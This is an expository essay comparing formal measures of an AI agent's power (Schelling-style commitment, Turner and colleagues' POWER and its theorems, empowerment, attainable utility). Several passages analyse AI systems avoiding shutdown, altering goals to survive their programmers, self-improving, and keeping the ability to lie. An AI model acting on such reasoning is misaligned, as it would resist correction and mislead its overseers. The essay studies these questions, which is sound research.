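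Some improvements put the system's goals at less risk. Salib grants that faster hardware would be relatively safe, though he thinks a very large increase in speed might still change what a system values. Exact copies would start with the same goals, but he points out that they could become rivals if each wanted *itself* to bend the most metal. Copies would pose less risk to a system that didn't mind which of them did the bending. Salib thinks AI1 might gladly let AI2 replace it if AI1 could make sure that AI2 shared its highest priorities.

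Omohundro and Bostrom also allow for agents with preferences about their own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. If improving itself would probably make it more compassionate, the change in its goals is a reason to do so. He compares an agent with little use for more intelligence to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. By contrast, he thinks an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions that could become the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

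An AI may not get to choose whether to work on self-improvement. A participant in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier* objects that developers will have AIs do this work as soon as they can, and that this has in some ways already started. If so, continued progress wouldn't refute Salib's claim about what AIs would prefer, but that preference would also slow progress less.

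### Keeping options against binding oneself

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has a reason to keep its options open. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a man who wants to buy a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying more would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

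The bet gives the buyer nothing new to do. He could have offered $16,000 before, and he has made every higher offer more expensive for himself. A measure that always rises when an agent gains options would therefore score him higher without the bet. For an agent acting alone, there is a good argument for such a measure. If $A$ is a set of options and $A'$ contains all of them and perhaps more, then

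$$\max_{a\in A'}u(a)\geq\max_{a\in A}u(a)$$

because the agent can always ignore the additions. The argument assumes that each option $a$ leads to the same result whichever set it belongs to. That isn't true of the house, because the seller refuses an offer of $16,000 from a buyer who can go higher and accepts it from one who can't. Bostrom makes a similar qualification about knowledge. In the usual formal models, extra information never makes an agent worse off, but these models assume that other agents can't see into its mind.

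The buyer's ends matter once the seller might refuse. Suppose he could settle at $19,000 without a bet, but with one he either gets the house for $16,000 or loses it. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, settling gains him $1,000 and a successful bet gains him $4,000, so he should bet if the chance of success is above 25%. If the house is worth $40,000 to him, the gains are $21,000 and $24,000, so he should bet only if the chance is above 87.5%. (He would also need a much larger forfeit, since $5,000 wouldn't stop him from paying more.) Both buyers want the house and want to save money, but the second has far more to lose if the sale falls through.

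Schelling describes several ways the tactic can fail. The seller may not know about the bet, or may pay the third party to cancel it. The seller may also have made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing. Omohundro likewise suggests that an agent might deter attackers by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself. This works only if the attackers believe it has done so.

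Giving up an option can also make an agent worse off, even when everyone knows the agent has given it up. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the AGI can't lie, it will tell the attacker when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak, and it will lose the castle half the time. If it can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says and will always raid the fields. The AGI should therefore keep the ability to lie if losing the castle is more than twice as bad for it as a raid. An AGI that cares mainly about the people working in the fields might prefer to give up that ability.

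### Which choices a power measure could have predicted

A power measure could have fully predicted the right choice in only one of the four conflicts, the house sale, and only if the seller was certain to give in. Either buyer would then rather pay $16,000 than $19,000, so a measure that allowed for the seller's response and counted the money left over would rank making the bet above not making it for both. A measure that counted the buyer's options without allowing for that response would wrongly rank the bet lower. If the bet had a 50% chance of working, no single ranking could fit both buyers, because only the one who values the house at $20,000 should make the bet.

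In the data centre case, a measure of power could have predicted the choice at some levels of risk. Counting data centres implies accepting any risk below 90%, which is right for the theorem prover. For the archive keeper, that rule is right when the risk is below 5% or above 90%, but wrong in between.

A power measure would have predicted the paperclip system's decision to change its goals, but for a reason that doesn't carry over to other cases. The measure leaves out the agent's ends, so keeping them adds nothing to the score. Any change that improved the system's chance of survival, even one that left it with no interest in paperclips, would score higher than no change. The change the system chose would still score higher if the programmers were more trusting and the system could expect more paperclips by keeping its goal.

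The same omission affects decisions about self-improvement. A more capable successor scores higher whatever its goals are, so the measure favours improving at once. Improving at once is right for the theorem prover when its developers are about to replace it, but wrong when it can safely wait.

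## Average optimal value: a measure that needs a distribution over goals

A power measure can leave out the agent's own ends and instead score a situation by how well agents with many different ends could do from it. Having money scores well by this standard, while being in a prison cell scores badly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a formula called POWER, following a view common among philosophers that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

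### The definition, part by part

Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. Each goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number $R(s)$ to being in each state $s$. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the agent's value function when its goal is $R$. A *goal distribution* $D$ gives the probability of each goal. POWER is then

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

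In the formula, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is what the agent gets if it follows the best plan for goal $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and collects that reward whatever it does next. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}$ averages the result over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

The fraction in front only changes the scale. The remaining rewards start one step in the future, so each has been multiplied by $\gamma$ at least once, and dividing by $\gamma$ removes one of those factors. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

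POWER assumes that the agent picks its plan after learning its goal. Suppose the reward in each state is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A single plan used for every goal would then earn an average of 1/2 per step from any starting state. States therefore differ in POWER only because the agent can adapt its plan to its goal better from some states than from others.

Turner and colleagues work out some small cases with these uniform rewards. In a dead end, the agent stays put forever and collects the same reward $x$ at each step, so the state's value is $x/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $x$ and rescaling leaves $x$, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

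Now take a junction, where the agent can stay for ever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It will settle wherever the reward is higher, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. Both numbers are below $z$ with probability $z^2$, and the average of the larger one is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-z^2)\,dz=\frac{2}{3}$$

With $n$ lasting options, the same calculation gives $n/(n+1)$, so a third option raises the score to 3/4 and a fourth to 4/5. Each further option adds less than the one before.

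A third state in the example has POWER between that of the other two. The agent can stay there or visit a neighbour, but from the neighbour it must return on the next step. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The state's POWER is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent to 7/12 for a perfectly patient one. The state would tie with the junction if we only counted reachable states.

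### The goals that go into the average

These scores depend on the uniform distribution as well as on the states, and Turner and colleagues state that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If the only possible goal rewards the dead end and nothing else, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the junction has a POWER of 0.

Mixed distributions fall in between, and we can calculate where the ranking changes. Turner (2022) proves in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the POWER of a state under a mixture of two goal distributions is the same mixture of its POWER under each. Suppose an observer gives probability $\theta$ to the goal that rewards only the dead end, and the rest to the uniform distribution. The dead end then scores $(1-\theta)/2+\theta$ and the junction scores $2(1-\theta)/3$. The scores are equal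 at $\theta=1/7$, so the dead end has more POWER if the observer gives that goal a probability above about 14%. If a machine's designers built it to shut down after finishing a task, 14% might be a low estimate of the chance that it wants only to be shut down.

However, the observer doesn't need to get the distribution exactly right, because Turner also proves that small changes in it make only small changes in POWER. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, shifting 5% of the probability from some goals to others can't change any state's score by more than 0.05. The dead end and the junction are 1/6 apart, so their order can't change as long as less than 1/12 of the probability moves. A wider gap would allow a larger error.

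A harder problem is how to put different goals on the same scale. Doubling all of a goal's rewards doesn't change the agent's choices, but it doubles that goal's influence on the average. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have either of two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for living in the north and 0 for living in the south, and the other does the reverse. North and south each score 1/2. If we double the rewards of the goal that favours the south, the south scores 1 and the north still scores 1/2, although an agent with either goal would behave as before. Turner shows that rescaling every goal by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged, but this doesn't determine how to scale two different goals relative to each other.

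Even using the uniform distribution requires a choice, because it assigns an independent reward to each state and someone has to decide what counts as a separate state. For example, a robot with a failing battery might be able to choose which of two rooms to stop in. If the model has one state for a robot with a flat battery, the robot's situation scores 1/2. If it has one such state for each room, the situation scores 2/3, the same as the junction. The robot can do no more in the second model than in the first. Its score is higher because the second model allows for goals that depend on which room it stops in.

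### How patient the agent is

POWER also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose that from state A the agent can move immediately to either of two terminal states, which it can never leave. From state B it must pass through a corridor before it can choose among four terminal states. With uniform rewards, A has a POWER of 2/3 for any $\gamma$.

For B, a result in Turner's dissertation about forced delays gives the answer. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and has a weight of $1-\gamma$, while everything after it has a weight of $\gamma$ and is worth 4/5, the average of the best of four:

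$$\text{POWER}(B)=(1-\gamma)\times\frac{1}{2}+\gamma\times\frac{4}{5}=0.5+0.3\gamma$$

This equals 2/3 when $\gamma=5/9$. B's POWER is 0.65 at $\gamma=0.5$, which is less than A's, and 0.77 at $\gamma=0.9$, which is more. If the corridor were longer, the agent would have to be more patient for B to have more POWER than A. With a corridor of ten steps, $\gamma$ would have to be above about 0.94.

Whether two options now give an agent more power than four options later depends on the horizon. An agent's impatience is part of its ends, so an observer who uses POWER to avoid guessing at those ends still has to guess how impatient the agent is.

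POWER is simpler at the extremes of $\gamma$ but leaves out a good deal. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, if every action has a certain result and rewards are independent, the state with the most POWER is the one with the most possible next states. At $\gamma=1$, only the long-run average reward counts, and Turner proves that all states have the same POWER if the agent can get from any state to any other. A perfectly patient agent that could always rebuild what it had lost would therefore have as much POWER after destroying its laboratory as before. States differ in POWER at this limit only when something is irreversible, which is why death and shutdown are so prominent in the theory.

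### Counting permutations instead of choosing a distribution

Turner and colleagues answer the objection that everything depends on the goal distribution. They start with any distribution and make others from it by reshuffling which states receive which rewards. The set of all the reshuffled versions is the distribution's *orbit*. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give it more POWER than the other state as give it less.

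In the world with the dead end, the junction and the junction's neighbour, one possible goal gives 0.9 in the dead end, 0.5 at the junction and 0.1 at the neighbour. (A single goal counts as a distribution that gives all its probability to one goal.) These three rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The dead end has more POWER than the junction in the two cases where it gets 0.9. The junction has more in the other four, because the 0.9 is then at the junction or its neighbour, and an agent at the junction can settle in either. Most of the assignments therefore favour the junction even though the original goal favoured the dead end, and any other three different rewards would give the same four-to-two split.

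Their theorem covers much larger worlds. An option counts only if it is the single best one for some goal at some discount rate. If the options at one state include a copy of all those that count at another, with different states in the corresponding roles, then at least as many distributions over goals give the first state more POWER as give the second more. The proof swaps the matching states, which turns every distribution that favors the second state into one that favors the first, and no two of them turn into the same one.

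A related theorem concerns what agents do rather than how much POWER they have. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, most permutations of any reward function make it optimal to avoid ending up in a given terminal state, provided there are at least two other places to settle. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man example in which going left kills the player immediately, while going in other directions leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes open. They conclude that if the rules stay the same and the rewards are shuffled, most reward functions favour staying alive. They expect that most reward functions would also favour avoiding deactivation for agents that people could deactivate.

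This result about survival doesn't require a distribution over goals. But the count gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice, and they add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A count of four to two therefore isn't a probability of two-thirds. Shuffling the rewards of a theorem-proving system would mostly produce goals that nobody would give a machine, such as being idle with exactly seven proofs in memory. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the count doesn't measure how hard it is.

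The theorem also doesn't apply to every pair of states. For A and B, with $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, neither set of options contains a copy of the other, because a terminal state the agent can enter now doesn't correspond to one it can enter a step later. The theorem ranks B higher only at $\gamma=1$, where the delay no longer matters. Many conflicts between subgoals have the same form. A backup makes some futures more likely and a faster computer makes others possible, and there is no reason to expect either set of futures to contain a copy of the other.

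These majority comparisons also need not produce a single ranking of states. For most members of an orbit, state B may have more POWER than state A, and for most, state C may have more than B, but these may not be the same members. Turner and colleagues note that they have proved these comparisons only for pairs of states.

They state other limits as well. The results concern optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and they "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent systems will seek power. (Turner's dissertation extends the argument to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.)

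### When the option with more POWER is a detour

Even with the right goal distribution and discount factor, an observer can't assume that most agents would choose the option with more POWER. That may seem true almost by definition, but Turner and colleagues give a counterexample.

Their agent can go north or north-east. Going north leaves three lasting outcomes available, and going north-east leaves only two of those three. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of the goals, those for which the outcome available only from the north is the best of the three. For the rest, the agent can reach the best outcome by either route, and the north-east route is more direct.

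An observer who predicted that the agent would take the option with more POWER would therefore be wrong two times out of three. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of what an agent can achieve under different goals, whereas the probability that an action is optimal is closer to a median. A few goals with a lot at stake can outweigh many goals with little at stake in a mean, but not in a median. Here, a very patient agent that took the unnecessary detour would lose at most about one step's reward out of a very long run, whereas an agent that went north-east when it wanted the third outcome would permanently lose access to that outcome.

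The stakes can be larger. Suppose three goals are equally probable, and the agent can achieve the following in two situations, X and Y.

| | First goal | Second goal | Third goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Situation Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Y has the much higher average, but an agent with either of the first two goals should choose X. If it chose Y, it would achieve a sixth less than it could have. In a more lopsided case from Turner's dissertation, where rewards tend to be high and the agent is very impatient ($\gamma=0.12$), the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with a probability of about 91%.

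Agents also use up POWER. Turner compares it to money, which a consumer earns in order to spend. In one of his examples, an agent first makes the move that gains the most POWER and then the move that gains the least, because the second move takes it to its goal. Someone who saw only the first move might conclude that the agent was seeking power, and would then predict the second move wrongly.

Turner proves that, at $\gamma=1$, no action leads to more POWER than staying put, wherever staying put is possible. An agent that tried to maximise POWER at every step could therefore wait at a junction forever, keeping all its options open and never taking any of them. A theorem-proving system of this kind would have no reason to stop preparing and start proving theorems.

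### Agents that can't find the best plan

This measure assumes the agent can find the best plan for any goal it has. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives strange results for people. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, for example, but few people would call that a power to win.

They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best plan for each goal with the plan the agent would actually follow, given what it knows. To show the difference, they describe a world with $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to the first of three terminal states, another leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third.

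An agent that explores by trying actions at random will soon find both terminal states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two. With uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, the right scores 3/4 and the left 2/3 by the original definition. For this agent, after a little exploration, the left still scores 2/3 but the right scores only 1/2. The ranking has reversed, though the world, the goal distribution and the discount factor are the same.

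This version can also measure the value of knowledge. An agent that knows nothing about the world and acts at random starts with a score of 1/2. Its score rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy terminal states, and would rise to 5/6 if it also learned the two secret actions. This puts learning and moving to a better position on the same scale, which would be necessary for POWER to settle a conflict between self-improvement and resources. But the size of each gain still depends on the goal distribution. If every goal rewarded only the common state on the right, the secret actions would add nothing. The observer must also find out how the agent would act on each goal it might have.

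### Agents unsure of their own future tastes

For some agents, an average over goals isn't an outsider's guess. The economist David Kreps studied such agents long before anyone proposed POWER. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a set of options now and will pick one option from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she always likes a set at least as much as any of its subsets. She may also strictly prefer two sets combined to either of them alone.

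A diner books a restaurant on Monday for Friday evening. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will want fish and a 30% chance that she will want steak. If getting the dish she wants is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0, a fish restaurant is worth 0.7 to her, a steakhouse is worth 0.3, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 1. If she already knew which dish she would want, the restaurant that serves both would be worth no more to her than the one that serves only that dish.

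Kreps proved a converse. Suppose that a person's choices among sets show a preference for flexibility and meet one further condition: if adding some options to a set is no improvement, then adding them is still no improvement after the set has grown in other ways. She then chooses *as if* she had a list of possible future tastes $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ with weights $p_1,p_2,\ldots$, and valued each set $A$ at

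$$U(A)=\sum_k p_k\max_{a\in A}u_k(a)$$

POWER has the same structure, with possible goals in place of tastes and the agent's available courses of action in place of dishes on the menu. For each goal, it takes the value of the best course of action, then averages these values.

The formulas differ in whose uncertainty they describe. The diner's average is her own expected utility, so it determines what she should give up for a longer menu. Suppose instead that she knows she will want fish, and a friend who doesn't know this books the table for her. Using the same calculation, the friend would still value the combined menu at 1 and the fish restaurant at 0.7. That is a reasonable way to book for someone whose tastes you don't know, but it would be a poor prediction of what she would book for herself, because she would choose the fish restaurant to save a dollar.

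An AI system could be in the diner's position. Turner's dissertation describes a game in which an AI system must act before a person tells it its objective. The system does best by maximising its expected performance over the objectives it might have. Keeping its options open is then part of its job, because it doesn't yet know which options it will need.

On a scale where shutdown is worth 0 and ten data centres are worth 1, one data centre was worth 0.1 to the theorem prover and 0.95 to the archive keeper. Suppose a system is equally likely to have either end and must decide whether to expand before it learns which. It should value one data centre at the average, 0.525, and so accept any risk of shutdown below 47.5% to get ten. An observer who gave the two ends equal probability and averaged would get the same limit, which is correct for this system. But if the system already knows its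 end, the correct limit is 90% for the theorem prover and 5% for the archive keeper. At a risk of 30%, the observer would wrongly expect the archive keeper to expand, and at 60% would wrongly expect the theorem prover to hold back.

Even if the average belongs to the agent, choices among menus alone don't reveal enough about the tastes and weights that go into it. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that earlier representations of this kind couldn't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. The diner would book the same tables if she thought she was equally likely to want fish or steak, but valued fish at 1.4 and steak at 0.6 when she wanted them. Only the products of probability and importance affect her choices, and these are still 0.7 and 0.3. POWER has the same ambiguity, since an observer can double a goal's probability or double its rewards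 with the same effect on its contribution to the average.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show that a richer set of choices identifies a person's set of possible future tastes almost uniquely. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to a shorter menu, such as a diner who avoids restaurants that serve steak because she expects to be tempted. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine choices among menus with the later choices from them. If the diner correctly anticipates what she will choose, her bookings on Monday and her orders on Friday together identify how likely she thinks each taste is and how much each would matter to her. Ahn and Sarver also describe a person who overlooks some of her future tastes. She would pay too little for a longer menu,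 and her orders on Friday would sometimes surprise her.

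## Empowerment and attainable utility: measures that need a horizon or a list of goals

POWER can't rank two situations until an observer has assigned a probability to every goal. An older measure, *empowerment*, doesn't require any goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began *Empowerment* (2005) with several things that are good to have for similar reasons. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money has more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello similarly discovered how much it helps to have many available moves.

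To measure this, Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observation as the message received. The more we can learn about the actions from the observation, the more influence the agent has over what it observes. Counting available actions would be cruder, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

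*Mutual information*, written $I(A;O)$, is the number of bits that an observation $O$ provides, on average, about the actions $A$. It depends on how the agent chooses, since an observation can't tell us anything new about an agent that always does the same thing. Empowerment is therefore the most information that any way of choosing could convey. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ starting from state $s$, and the observation $O_n$ that follows the last of them,

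$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;O_n\mid s)$$

where $p(a^n)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel.

Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, and each button lights its own lamp. The lamp shows which button the agent pressed, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the wrong lamp lights 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the lamps light at random, it is zero. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In base 2, four observations give 2 bits and eight give 3.

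Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so a traveller whose ticket is valid on eight trains has 3 bits of empowerment even if she always takes the same one. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, so an agent that maximised empowerment would try to stay alive. But the title of Klyubin and colleagues' paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, limits its advice to cases where nothing else is at stake, and something else usually is at stake when two subgoals conflict.

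### How many steps to look ahead

An agent that can tell all outcomes apart could start from either of two states in a deterministic world. From the first state, it must move to one of four dead ends and stay there, so after $n$ steps it could be in any of four places. From the second, it must choose between two new branches at every step, and the branches never rejoin, so after $n$ steps it could be in any of $2^n$ places.

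| Steps ahead ($n$) | Four dead ends | Two branches at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 2 bits | 10 bits |

The dead ends score higher at one step, the states tie at two, and the branching state scores higher from three steps on. The definition doesn't specify which row to use. In the paper that defines POWER, Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. An observer could match the horizon to the agent's patience, but would have to guess how patient the agent is, as with POWER.

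What counts as one step also depends on how an agent's actions are defined. Suppose a robot needs ten single-pace commands to reach the end of a corridor, and its designers replace them with one command. The rooms there now fall within a one-step horizon, although the robot can physically do no more than before. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) criticises empowerment for this sort of sensitivity to how actions are encoded.

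Salge and colleagues show the effect of the horizon in a maze of 100 cells, where an agent can stay put or move in four directions. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a tiny room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, because the room's walls lie just beyond the neighbouring cells. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected ones, where it can reach 46. With a hundred steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and no longer distinguishes better positions from worse ones.

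### What the sensors can distinguish

Klyubin and colleagues define control entirely by what the agent perceives. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of its firing, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

Salge and colleagues describe an experiment with a box in the middle of a grid and an agent that looks five steps ahead. If the agent can push the box but senses only its own position, every cell has the same empowerment. If it can do the same things but also senses where the box is, cells near the box have more, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. When the box is too heavy to push, it only gets in the way, so cells near it have less empowerment whether or not the agent can see it. Richer sensors don't always make the measure more useful. If the agent's sensors recorded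 every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would produce a different observation, and all states would have the same empowerment.

Someone has to decide which differences between possible futures count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit with a sensor that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), the logarithm formula works for any finite future variable. For a theorem-proving system, we could count the different proofs it might have finished, the positions its cooling fans might be in, or the patterns it might have written to its disk. Proofs are the obvious choice only because we already know that the system's end is to prove theorems.

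Empowerment puts acting and sensing on the same scale. *Prediction and Empowerment* notes that an agent can control more of what it observes either by reaching more states or by distinguishing between more of them. For example, a robot that can reach four rooms, but whose blurred camera shows only which pair of rooms it is in, has 1 bit of empowerment. A better camera would let it distinguish all four rooms, and faster wheels would let it reach eight rooms in four distinguishable pairs. Either upgrade would raise its empowerment to 2 bits, so the two are equal by this measure. But the robot needs the camera if it has to deliver a parcel to a particular room, and the wheels if it has to sweep as many floors as possible.

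### Two cases where empowerment misses a difference

Turner and colleagues give two further counterexamples. In one, empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it never settles to a long-run value. This happens, for example, if an agent starts at a hub with four rooms and must alternate between entering a room and returning to the hub. Its empowerment is 2 bits when $n$ is odd, because it can reach any of the four rooms, and 0 bits when $n$ is even, because it can only be at the hub.

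The other counterexample has two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens on the way. For example, a traveller will have lunch in one of two towns and then spend the night in one of four cities. On the first railway, each town has trains to two of the cities, and no city has trains from both towns. On the second, each town has trains to all four cities. Her empowerment is 1 bit at lunchtime and 2 bits at night on both railways. But if she wants to have lunch in one town and sleep in a city that the first railway connects only to the other town, she has to choose between them on that railway, while on the second she can do both.

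Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted for such cases, perhaps by looking at the agent's whole path and allowing only plans that always take the same action in the same state. That would give the hub 2 bits at every horizon. It would also give the traveller 2 bits on the limited railway, which allows four journeys, and 3 bits on the other, which allows eight. But it wouldn't settle the comparison between the four dead ends and the branching state, where the number of possible paths still depends on how far ahead we look.

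### The case for leaving out rewards

Empowerment is attractive mainly because nobody has to write a reward function. Salge and colleagues describe it as local, universal and task-independent. An agent can compute it from what its actions do nearby, and the same formula applies whatever the agent's body or task. Empowerment can also give some information about places beyond the horizon. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other cells. Salge and colleagues don't know how generally this holds, and they point out that a world could be completely different just beyond the horizon.

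Salge and colleagues also report that agents maximising empowerment have balanced a pole and solved other control problems without a reward for doing so. The method works for the pole partly because a fallen pole leaves the agent few options. They warn against using it when the desired state has low empowerment, because the agent won't try to reach that state.

Later work applies empowerment to language model agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines *effective empowerment* as mutual information averaged over the states that an agent encounters while following its own policy. Because it doesn't maximize over all possible policies, it depends on the model and its prompt as well as on the environment. The paper proposes it as a proxy for capability, on the grounds that an agent with more influence over the future will earn more reward on average if rewards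 are uniformly distributed.

A simple case shows what this assumption does. With uniform rewards, the best of $k$ lasting outcomes is worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, as in the POWER examples. If an agent can bring about any of them, then $k=2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ and this average is

$$\frac{2^{\mathfrak{E}}}{2^{\mathfrak{E}}+1}$$

If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best reward an agent can reach averages 0.80 with 2 bits of empowerment and 0.89 with 3 bits. Under that assumption, empowerment in this case ranks situations just as POWER does, and higher empowerment means higher average reward. But if only one outcome has any value, and only the agent with 2 bits can reach it, that agent does better.

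### Nine bits of influence and nothing worth having

Some researchers use empowerment to design assistants that help people without working out what those people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes several of these methods. Du and colleagues (2020) added a reward for the variety of final states the person could reach. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states, without trying to infer her rewards.

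Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then show how badly such an assistant could go wrong. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can give her a board with seven switches, none of which has anything to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the assistant can let her attain whichever goal she has. She can then attain any of the four at any of the three steps, or never attain one, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would give her the switches, although she could then attain none of her goals. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the AI system Claude carried out their derivations, but this example is easy to check by hand.)

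They also prove a result that supports a more limited use of empowerment. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of $N$ goals, no two of which can be achieved together, and she can attain whichever one she has. The outcome then reveals her goal, so it carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information about it. That information could only have reached the outcome through her actions, so her empowerment must be at least $\log_2 N$ bits. If she has two possible goals and only a 90% chance of attaining each, the minimum is 0.53 bits. A person with four such goals but only 1 bit of empowerment therefore can't reliably attain all four, but even 9 bits wouldn't guarantee that she can attain any of them.

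Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes per state. They compared each state's empowerment with a score that rises with the average chance of attaining a goal there. The rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures ordered about 79% of the pairs of states the same way. As they acknowledge, this is a favourable test, because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no irrelevant switches.

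Empowerment also stays the same when the controls are scrambled. If someone rearranges the keys on a keyboard, each key still has a distinct effect, so the typist's empowerment doesn't change, but she will type nonsense until she learns the new layout. An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment can also reduce other people's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which this happened to a bystander in 27–56% of the environments tested.

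One way to stop irrelevant switches from counting is to count only goals that the person could attain, which requires a list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure by Heitzig and Potham (2026) called individual power. If $C(s,g)$ is the chance that the person would attain goal $g$ from state $s$ if she pursued it, her individual power is

$$\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. Suppose one state gives her a 50% chance at each of four goals, and another makes one goal certain and the other three impossible. With an exponent of 1.5, the sums are 1.41 and 1, so the first state scores higher. With an exponent of 2, the sums are equal. With an exponent of 3, they are 0.5 and 1, so the second state scores higher. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require an exponent above 1, which allows either ranking.

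### Attainable utility and a penalty for changing it

An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is how well it could do at that goal from its current state $s$. If the goal has reward function $R$, this is the optimal value $V^*_R(s)$. POWER averages this value over a distribution of goals, but we can also keep a separate value for each goal on a list. An action might then raise the value for one goal and lower it for another, and we can't say whether the agent is better off overall until we decide how to combine the values.

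Turner and colleagues used such a list to make AI systems more cautious, rather than to predict what they would choose. They worried that designers might give a system the wrong reward function and notice too late. A factory robot might break expensive equipment on its way to a target, and correcting its reward function afterwards wouldn't mend the equipment. The damage would set back many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises the robot for changing how well it could do at other goals.

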